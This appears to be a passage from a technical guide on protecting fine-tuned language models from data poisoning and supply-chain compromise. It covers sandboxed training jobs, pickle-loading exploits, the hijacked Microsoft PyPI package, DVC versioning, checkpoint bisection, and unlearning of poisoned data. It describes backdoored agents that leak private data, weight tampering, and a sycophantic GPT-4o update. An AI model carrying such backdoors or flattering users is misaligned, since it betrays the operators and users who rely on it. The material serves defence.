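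A well-isolated job can read the base model and one customer's approved file, and write only its own results. It can connect only to approved addresses, its credentials expire soon after the work should be finished, and the operator deletes the whole environment afterwards. AWS lets Bedrock customers run fine-tuning jobs through a private network and record all traffic in and out of them, which helps customers discover leaks, though only blocking traffic prevents them.

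Permissions are easy to set too broadly. In 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that custom training jobs on Google's Vertex AI platform had far more access than they should have, as SC Media reported. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a related flaw that could have let an attacker obtain a team's models and fine-tuned adapters if the team downloaded and deployed a poisoned model. Google fixed both flaws.

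Some model files run code as soon as a program loads them, usually because they use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and whoever makes the file can add instructions that do something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* reports that hosting services often ran untrusted models in this format, which could have given an attacker access to other customers' models.

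The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a description of their layout. An operator that has to open a pickle file can do so in an environment with no network access or credentials, then save the weights in the safer format. The conversion removes any malware but not a backdoor, which is in the weights themselves.

### The Microsoft package of November 2026

The association could train on 5,000 clean emails and still lose control of them through the software it uses. For example, the malicious releases of Microsoft's agent toolkit on 17 November could steal data from a team that had installed the toolkit but never used it. Help Net Security reports that the added code ran whenever Python started in an environment that had either release installed. Most software for training models runs on Python.

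The code searched files and up to 300 other running processes for credentials, then sent what it found to an outside address. It also requested new credentials from cloud services, although the security company StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed that the services issued any. If the association had been training its model in the same environment, the attacker might have gained access to the email archive or the finished model. With write access, the attacker could have replaced either.

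Speaking to Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen, a technology executive at the software company Coder, recommended limiting the damage from such code with environments that exist for a single job, credentials that expire within an hour, and a block on connections to unapproved addresses. The block would probably have helped most in this case, since the malware had to send what it stole to the attacker. Short-lived credentials offer less protection because, as IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out, even these are valuable to an attacker who takes them immediately.

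Paulsen also advises teams to install software from their own store of approved versions. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious release after 31 minutes and removed the second about eight minutes after upload. A team that waited a day before approving any new version would have avoided both.

TechRadar estimates that people downloaded the malicious releases about 150 times. At the toolkit's average rate of 287 downloads an hour, however, the first release alone would account for about 150 downloads, and both releases for nearly 190. Neither figure is reliable, because the public statistics do not separate the malicious releases from the rest.

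Nobody has explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish. Microsoft closed the toolkit's source repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when the repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. The company told anyone who had installed the releases to rebuild their environment completely and replace every credential accessible from it.

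Isolation would have limited the theft, but it cannot protect a model from malicious software inside the training job. The job has to read the training file and write the finished weights, so software running there can alter both. As far as the published analyses show, this malware stole credentials and did not alter models.

### How providers keep customers apart

Microsoft promises customers of Foundry, its platform for running and fine-tuning AI models, that nobody else can use their custom models. It does not share their training data with other customers or with OpenAI, and does not train foundation models on the data without permission. It encrypts custom models while they are not deployed, and customers can delete them at any time. Features still in preview may not meet all these conditions. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* similarly says that Bedrock uses fine-tuning data only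 for fine-tuning, not to train Amazon's base Titan models.

These promises mainly protect confidentiality, and keeping them depends on software that can have flaws.

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in Vertex AI that let an outsider replace a customer's model during upload. *Pickle in the Middle* explains that Google's software for developers put the model in a storage area with a predictable name, unless the customer chose another area. The software checked that the area existed but not that it belonged to the customer. An outsider who had already claimed the name would receive the model and could swap it for another before Google's service collected it. The file used a pickle-based format, so the replacement could also run code when Google's server loaded it. In Unit 42's demonstration, this code exposed credentials that gave access to other models in the same Google-managed project.

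Even if the customer's data and training had both been sound, the customer would still have deployed the attacker's model. The service would have detected the swap if it had compared the file's hash with one that the customer recorded before upload.

Google added a random element to the storage name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0 of the software. Customers install this software themselves, so they remain exposed until they update it, and some may not know that they need to. When The Hacker News (2026) reported on the flaw in June, neither Unit 42 nor Google's bulletins listed a CVE identifier for it. Many security tools use these public identifiers to find vulnerable software.

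Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* had already described a similar flaw on 20 February. Predictable storage names in another part of Vertex AI could also let an outsider run code in a customer's environment. Google had fixed that flaw by version 1.133.0, but Unit 42 found the same weakness in the upload feature of versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

Providers can also mix up customers once a model is running. Another entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reports that in September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI was sending some responses to the wrong recipients. The fault affected certain models from other companies, including Claude and Llama, and some that customers had deployed themselves, though not those deployed at dedicated or private endpoints. Google finished fixing the fault five days after discovering it.

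### Adapters

The simplest way to keep custom models separate is to give each customer a full copy of the base model, but this is very expensive when the model is large. An adapter, a small set of added weights, lets many customers share one copy. The best-known kind is LoRA, which may be responsible for subliminal learning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a cheaper way to fine-tune.

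Much of a language model's calculation consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a large table of weights, the matrix W. With LoRA, W stays fixed and training adjusts two much thinner matrices, A and B. The service then computes

output = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

B starts as all zeros, so the custom model is initially identical to the base model. Training then changes A and B to reduce the loss on the customer's examples.

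Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. If the adapter has a rank of 8, A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 8. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the general formula for the adapter's size, which here comes to

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

That is about 0.4 per cent of the size of W. These dimensions are realistic, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses them as its example.

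The saving over a whole model can be much larger, because an adapter doesn't have to cover every matrix. Hu and colleagues needed an adapter of only 35 megabytes for GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes. One copy of GPT-3 and a hundred adapters would therefore take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35,000 gigabytes for a hundred full copies.

When the association sends a request, the service adds the association's BA to the shared W. The next customer's request uses the same W with a different BA. A poisoned adapter therefore affects only its own customer's requests, provided the service always selects the right adapter.

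Removing a separate adapter restores the base model exactly, because W never changed. It also removes everything useful the adapter had learned, and it doesn't remove any backdoor that was already in the base model.

An operator can instead merge the adapter by calculating W + BA once and storing the result as the model's new weights. This avoids extra work on each request but no longer keeps the customer's changes separate from the base. Hu and colleagues note that W can be recovered by subtracting BA, though the result may be inexact because computers round, and operators often store weights to only about three significant digits. For example, if an adapter adds 0.0456 to a weight of 0.00123, the computer stores the sum, 0.04683, as 0.0468. Subtracting 0.0456 then gives 0.0012 instead of 0.00123. The operator should therefore keep an untouched copy of the base model.

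An adapter's small size does not limit how badly the model can behave. For example, Microsoft used LoRA to train some of the backdoored models in its scanner tests.

### Permissions and staged release

A custom model can do less damage if it has little power to act. The association's model only has to choose one of a few repair categories. The surrounding software can reject any other output, and the model needs no access to rent accounts or outgoing email. A backdoor could then at worst make the model put a repair in the wrong category, which would still be dangerous for a gas leak.

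Narrow permissions matter more for agents. The backdoored agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained sent private information to an outside server. Restricting them to approved servers would have prevented this. But an agent that serves a shop's customers has to handle their addresses and send them messages, so it could still leak private information.

Staged release limits how many people use a new model at first. For example, three of the association's clerks might choose categories as usual for a month while the model also assigns them in the background. Nobody would act on the model's answers, and the association could investigate every case where they differed from the clerks' choices.

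On a very large service, even a small trial reaches many people. One per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 5 million people. A trial may also fail to reveal the problem. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group, whose members liked it. And if one conversation in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

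### Whose integrity a sandbox protects

OWASP recommends sandboxing as a safeguard against poisoning, but sandboxing a model mainly protects other people's models and does less to preserve the integrity of the sandboxed model itself.

Suppose a dishonest tenant gets 60 poisoned emails through the association's quarantine. The service trains the association's adapter in an isolated job and lets nobody else use it. Each boundary works as designed, and the base model and every other customer's model are unharmed. But the association's model has learned to put certain repairs in the wrong category, and its tenants suffer the consequences. Of the three arrangements, only quarantine could have prevented this, and only if a check had recognised the emails as poisoned.

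Confinement is also of limited use against a fraudster who trains a model to write scams. It keeps the model away from other customers, but the fraudster can still send the scams to anyone.

Sandboxing helps even less with shared models trained on ratings, because every user's ratings change the same weights. A provider could in principle train a separate adapter for each user, so that a false rating affected only the person who gave it. At 35 megabytes each, adapters for 500 million users would take up 17.5 million gigabytes. Providers also collect ratings to improve the model for everyone, and with separate adapters, a user's honest ratings would improve it only for that user.

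### Keeping user information in a searchable store

The searchable database that OWASP recommends for user-supplied information usually stores each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and compares the two lists, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Entries on the same subject as the question tend to score close to 1. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

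The advantage is that an operator can correct a mistake immediately. If the association deletes a tenant's false claim about boiler safety from the store, the next answer will not draw on it, as long as no copies remain elsewhere.

Unlike shared weights, a store can also separate users. The association can limit each search to the records of the tenant who is asking and documents that staff have approved, so a tenant who writes something false misleads only themselves.

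Without such limits, a store may be easier to poison than a model. One false entry among 100,000 is 0.001 per cent of the data. But if the software retrieves three entries for a question about boilers and one is false, that is a third of the entries the model works from. In the *Utility Under Attack* experiments on stored notes, a small share of false entries cut accuracy sharply.

OWASP advises operators to protect a searchable store with the same controls as training data, because both determine how a model behaves. The association would still have to check what goes into the store and record who wrote it.

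Retrieval also cannot replace every kind of fine-tuning. It works well for facts that change, such as opening hours or the current plumber's name. Sorting repairs the way experienced clerks do is a skill. The software could retrieve a few similar emails as examples, but a model trained on thousands may do it better.

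## Version control for datasets and models, and rollback

Once the housing association has trained a model on thousands of emails, it needs to know which emails it used. It may also want to restore last month's model if this month's starts marking gas leaks as routine. Programmers meet the same two needs with version control, which keeps every earlier state of a program and records who changed what. Data version control does this for datasets and models.

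### How DVC stores a dataset

Git, the usual version control tool for code, saves the state of a project as a commit. It works well for small text files but handles gigabytes of training data badly. DVC, an open-source tool, works alongside Git. According to DVC's project page, Git keeps the code and some small placeholder files, while the data go into a separate cache.

When the association adds its folder of emails, DVC hashes each file and stores it under a name made from the hash. In the example in DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, a file whose hash begins "ec1d29" goes into a folder named "ec", with the rest of the hash as its file name. DVC then lists all the files in the email folder with their hashes, hashes the list, and writes the list's hash into a text file a few lines long, which the association commits to Git.

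The commit identifies the exact dataset. Changing one word in an email changes that email's hash. This changes the list and its hash, so the folder no longer matches the text file. To restore the October dataset, staff check out the October commit in Git, and DVC fetches every file on the list.

DVC stores a file only once, even if it appears in several versions of a dataset. In DVC's *Tutorial*, adding 1,000 pictures to a set of photographs increases its size from 43 to 67 megabytes. Keeping both versions should take about 67 megabytes rather than 110. The saving disappears if a dataset of emails is kept in one large file, because DVC stores the whole file again after any change. Keeping each email in its own file also makes it possible to see which of 5,000 emails changed. Fine-tuning services take a single file, but a script can assemble one just before upload.

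### The full record behind a model

Knowing the dataset is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. The association needs a chain of six entries for each model it trains:

| Entry | What to record | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | The commit and the hash of the list of emails | Which examples the model learned from |
| Code | The commit of the filtering and training scripts, and the versions of other software | A bug that mixed up two categories |
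| Settings | Passes through the data, step size, batch size, random seed | Damage from training too long or in steps that were too large |
| Base checkpoint | Its name, version and hash | A fault that was there before fine-tuning |
| Resulting checkpoint | The hash of the new weights | Whether the model in use is the one that staff tested |
| Test results | The scores, and the version of the test questions | When a fault first appeared |

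DVC can fill in much of this automatically. The association defines training as a "stage" by listing its inputs, command, outputs and scores. The stage can also take its settings from a file, and DVC's *Defining Pipelines* gives the learning rate, number of passes and batch size as examples.

Somebody can use this record to repeat a training run, but may not get the same weights. According to DVC's documentation, output is consistent only if the code does not depend on random numbers, the time or the hardware. Training normally uses random numbers, and Pallakonda and colleagues' four backdoored models behaved very differently even though only the random seed had changed. The association should therefore keep the checkpoints as well as the instructions for making them.

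OWASP advises operators to record a hash of the approved weights after training, then check the weights against it before deployment and at every update. Customers of a fine-tuning service may never receive the weights, and if they don't, they cannot do this check. They can record the settings, the job number and a hash of the data they uploaded, but they have to rely on the provider for the rest of the record.

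### Finding a bad batch

Suppose the association updates its model every week by training the latest checkpoint on that week's emails, and saves each new checkpoint. After 16 weeks, staff notice that the model marks every repair in one block of flats as routine. The original model didn't do this, so the fault could have first appeared in any of the 16 checkpoints.

Testing the checkpoints in order could take 15 tests. Testing the middle one and discarding half the range each time takes four. If batch 11 caused the fault, the search goes like this:

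| Test | Checkpoint | Result | Where the first bad checkpoint must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Good | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | Bad | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | Good | 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 11 | Bad | 11 |

For n checkpoints, the number of tests is log₂ n, rounded up, so a year of weekly checkpoints needs only six. If each checkpoint is a 35-megabyte adapter, like the one for GPT-3, 16 checkpoints take up only 560 megabytes.

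The search works only if staff can reproduce the fault. If a bad checkpoint misbehaves in a fraction q of attempts, the chance that k attempts all look normal is (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 10 per cent, staff need about 30 attempts per checkpoint to reduce that chance to 4 per cent. If they mark a bad checkpoint as good, the search continues in the wrong half of the checkpoints, and later tests may not reveal the mistake.

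For the search to work, the fault must also persist once the model has learned it. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues trained into a Llama model almost vanished after enough training on clean data. If the association's model picked up the fault in week 3, lost it by week 8 and learned it again in week 11, the search would find batch 11 but miss batch 3.

A search can correctly identify the checkpoint where a fault first appears and still miss most of the poisoned data. Suppose an attacker sends ten poisoned emails a week and the backdoor needs about 80 to work. The search finds that the fault first appears in checkpoint 8, but batch 8 contains only ten of the 160 poisoned emails. Staff should start by reading that batch, then use the provenance records to look for the same senders in every other week.

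### When all the data went in together

If the association had instead mixed all 16 batches and trained on them in one run, every checkpoint would have been trained on emails from throughout the file. Comparing checkpoints would show how long the model trained before the fault appeared, but would give little evidence of which batch caused it.

Staff can retrain on part of the data, but each test then requires a training run. Testing each half of the batches separately can also miss the backdoor. If the file holds 60 poisoned emails, spread evenly, and the backdoor needs 50, neither half produces it. It is safer to train on batches 1 to 8, then on 1 to 4 or 1 to 12 depending on the result, and so on. Each longer set includes all the poison in the shorter ones, so the same four-step search applies. However, the search finds only the batch that brought the total up to the threshold, and near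 the threshold staff would need several runs with different seeds.

Data attribution avoids most of this retraining by estimating how much each example contributed to a particular answer. Let g* be the direction of weight change that raises the loss on the bad answer fastest, and gᵢ the same for training example i. A training step of size η on example i changes the weights by −ηgᵢ, which changes the loss on the bad answer by about

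−η (g* · gᵢ)

If g* · gᵢ is large and positive, training on that email made the bad answer more likely. Staff can rank all 5,000 emails by this value and read the top 100. Influence functions, a more elaborate method, estimate how the finished model would differ if an example had been left out. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to find poisoned examples, then removes the effects of those examples.

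Attribution requires an example of the bad answer, so it only helps once somebody has noticed the fault. The estimate is also based on small steps, while training takes thousands of them. An innocent email about the same block of flats may also rank highly, so a person should read the results before deleting anything.

### Does versioning detect manipulation?

The OWASP list recommends versioning datasets to detect tampering. This works for changes made after someone has recorded a version. If a clerk alters 50 categories in the approved October dataset, the hashes of the 50 affected files no longer match the recorded ones, so reviewers can see which files to examine.

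Like any hash check, DVC will not detect poisoned emails that were in the dataset from the start. It helps only slightly with emails added later. When November's version adds 300 emails, DVC reports 300 changes but cannot identify which are malicious.

The check also fails if an attacker can rewrite the history. Git allows this, and GitLab's *Purge Git data* describes staff doing it to remove something they had committed by mistake. Git chains its commits by hash, like the entries in the association's provenance log, so the association should again regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. It should also block forced changes to its main history.

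DVC's file specification lists MD5 as the only hash it supports, and cryptographers have known since 2004 how to create two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest supplier could prepare such a pair in advance. This weakness matters little for catching accidental changes, but an association worried about its suppliers should also record a SHA-256 hash of each approved dataset. DVC reuses saved hashes, so a security check should recompute them.

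### Comparing a model's weights with the original

Version control of weights matters because an attacker may change a model without touching its data, as Microsoft did in its Lazarus research by editing a few neurons. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights.

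Kevin Kirkwood complained in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates. That is true of the company's blog article, but the research paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), reports some for detection without the original weights. The researchers had two AI models audit 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones, one at a time. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint to inspect the weights and run the model, and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

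| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

If either auditor flags a model as tampered with, the result deserves attention, because both rarely flagged unedited models. A clean verdict is much weaker evidence. Astra never gave one, and Opus gave one to 41.2 per cent of the edited checkpoints and 93.2 per cent of the unedited ones. A clean verdict from Opus therefore multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.412/0.932, or about 0.44. If one downloaded model in a thousand had such an edit, that verdict would lower the risk to roughly one in 2,300.

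The researchers also trained a small classifier on measurements of the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints in the test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The edited checkpoints in both training and testing came from the same family of edits to the same three base models, so Kirkwood's other objection, that an attacker could design around a scanner, still stands.

An organisation that keeps good versions often doesn't need such a scan. If somebody edits the association's model between training and deployment, its hash will no longer match the approved one, and the association can reject the file without understanding the edit. Keeping the adapter separate also helps with downloaded models, because staff can check the base against the developer's published hash and then need to examine only the adapter. Neither hash check can find a backdoor that predates the recorded hash.

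### Restoring and retraining

The quickest remedy is to restore a checkpoint from before the fault or to remove the adapter. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. How quickly an organisation can roll back depends on its preparation, and a small one that has deleted its old checkpoints cannot restore them. OWASP recommends deployment tools that support rollback.

Going back to checkpoint 10 also discards everything useful the model learned in the next six weeks. If only batch 11 is bad, the association can recover most of this by training checkpoint 10 on batches 12 to 16. That takes five batches of training, compared with 15 if it started again from the base model.

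Retraining without the bad data removes its influence completely if staff have found all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a test in which 1 per cent of the training data was manipulated, and retraining without 80 per cent of the manipulated examples failed to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the poison left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model. If the association finds 240 of 300 poisoned emails, the remaining 60 may be enough to create a backdoor.

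### Does machine unlearning remove poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to produce the model that retraining without the bad examples would have given, with much less computation. The simplest methods continue training on the remaining good data. Others reverse the training steps for the bad examples, retrain only the last layers of the model, or weaken the weights that matter most for the bad examples.

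In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They supplied each method with the exact set of poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. They used an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the main tests, they poisoned 1.5 per cent of the training data, which amounted to 750 images and 375 reviews.

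No method removed every kind of poison, and success on one task did not carry over to another. Continued training on good data worked fairly well against poison meant to lower general accuracy. In the worst case, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 per cent, while retraining reached 89.2. Continued training usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Some methods did more damage than the attack. Continuing to train only the last layers lowered one poisoned classifier's accuracy from 81.7 to 71.2 per cent, and two other methods left it no better than chance.

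The team also found that the usual test of unlearning can give false reassurance. That test looks at whether the model still has a suspiciously low loss on the deleted examples, and most of the methods did well on it. So the researchers devised a stricter one. They added a small random pattern ξ to the numbers representing each poisoned example and kept a copy of the pattern. After unlearning, they calculated g, the direction of change in the original example that raises the model's loss fastest, and then

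I = (g · ξ) / (ε |g|)

where ε is the typical size of the added noise. If the model has kept no trace of the patterns, I averages zero over many examples. A positive average shows that something remains. By this measure, none of the methods matched retraining on either model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary ones, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to reverse the shift. They also seem to move the weights in directions in which clean training hardly moves them. If δ is the shift caused by the poison and g is the direction in which clean data moves the weights, then g · δ is close to zero, and a step along g barely reduces the shift. This agrees with the earlier argument about why clean examples may leave a backdoor in place. The team tested both explanations only on much simpler models,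 so they remain hypotheses.

Other work is a little more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when the operator had identified only 10 per cent of the poisoned data, which retraining cannot do. Schoepf and Foster refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But the original version was among the eight methods that Pawelczyk's team found inadequate. *MUBox* (2025), which tested unlearning on image models with all the poisoned data identified, also found that its success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

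The case for unlearning is weak for a custom model, because unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, and fine-tuning again on 5,000 emails takes little compute. The case is stronger when the poison entered during pretraining or when nobody can find most of it, though there is little evidence yet from models close to the size of current ones. An operator who tries unlearning should first compare the result with a retrained model at a smaller scale.

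### Models and data made with the bad model

Rollback restores an earlier model but leaves everything produced with the faulty one unchanged. Suppose that from week 11 the association's clerks saw the model's suggested category beside each new email and usually accepted it. Batches 12 to 16 would then contain many of the faulty model's categories, recorded as the clerks' own. Restoring checkpoint 10 and training it on those batches would reintroduce the fault, even if batch 11 were left out. Staff would first have to recheck the categories, starting with those for the block of flats.

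The same applies to synthetic data, which is written by a model, and to smaller models trained on a larger model's answers. Reading the examples may not be enough to find a problem, because a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when the text shows no sign of them. This is called subliminal learning, and it is a particular concern when the two models share a base model.

Here staff need to trace records forwards as well as backwards. The record for each synthetic dataset should include the checkpoint that produced it, and the record for each model should list its datasets. Staff can then start from checkpoint 11 and list everything that descends from it. DVC can rerun later steps when an earlier one changes, but only if they are recorded in the same project. For models that leave the organisation, *Lazare, veni foras* recommends a signed manifest that documents a model's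 relationship to earlier versions and its later fine-tuning. Such a manifest identifies who needs a warning, but it doesn't show whether a descendant has inherited the fault. Finding that out requires a test, and the alternative is to retrain the descendant anyway.

### Erasure requests

Version control keeps old data, which can conflict with people's right under European data protection law to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. In the forum thread *How do I remove files which are no longer tracked by DVC*, a user had removed a folder from a project but could still retrieve it through an older commit.

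DVC has a separate command for deleting stored data. According to DVC's *gc*, the command keeps every file that the commits in a chosen range refer to, and deletes remote copies only if the user asks. A tenant's email in the October dataset will therefore survive as long as the range includes October's commit.

Storing each email in its own file makes erasure easier, because the association can delete that file from the cache and every backup without changing the history. Nobody can then restore the October dataset in full, but its list of hashes still shows that exactly one email is missing. Erasing text committed to Git itself is harder, because it requires rewriting the history that protects against tampering. GitLab warns that even then the old data may remain until staff purge it by hand. Training data should therefore stay out of Git from the beginning.

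The checkpoints are also a problem, because an email in batch 3 influenced every checkpoint from the third to the sixteenth. According to Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld in *Hard to Forget*, strict interpretations of the right to erasure extend to trained models. Retraining without the person's data fully removes its influence but takes a lot of computation. Unlearning again takes less computation but is imperfect. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models could still be distinguished from retrained ones even when all the data were clean, which the paper treats as a privacy risk.

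The association could retrain every month, leaving out any emails erased since the last run, and delete checkpoints after a fixed period. Deleting them after three months limits how long an erased email can influence a stored model, but if staff discover a backdoor in the fourth month after it was introduced, they will have no clean checkpoint to restore.

Attackers can also exploit erasure requests. *Hard to Forget* shows that users can make some unlearning methods slow and compute-intensive by submitting carefully chosen data and then demanding its removal. Scheduled retraining is less vulnerable to this attack because leaving out one email takes about as much compute as leaving out any other.
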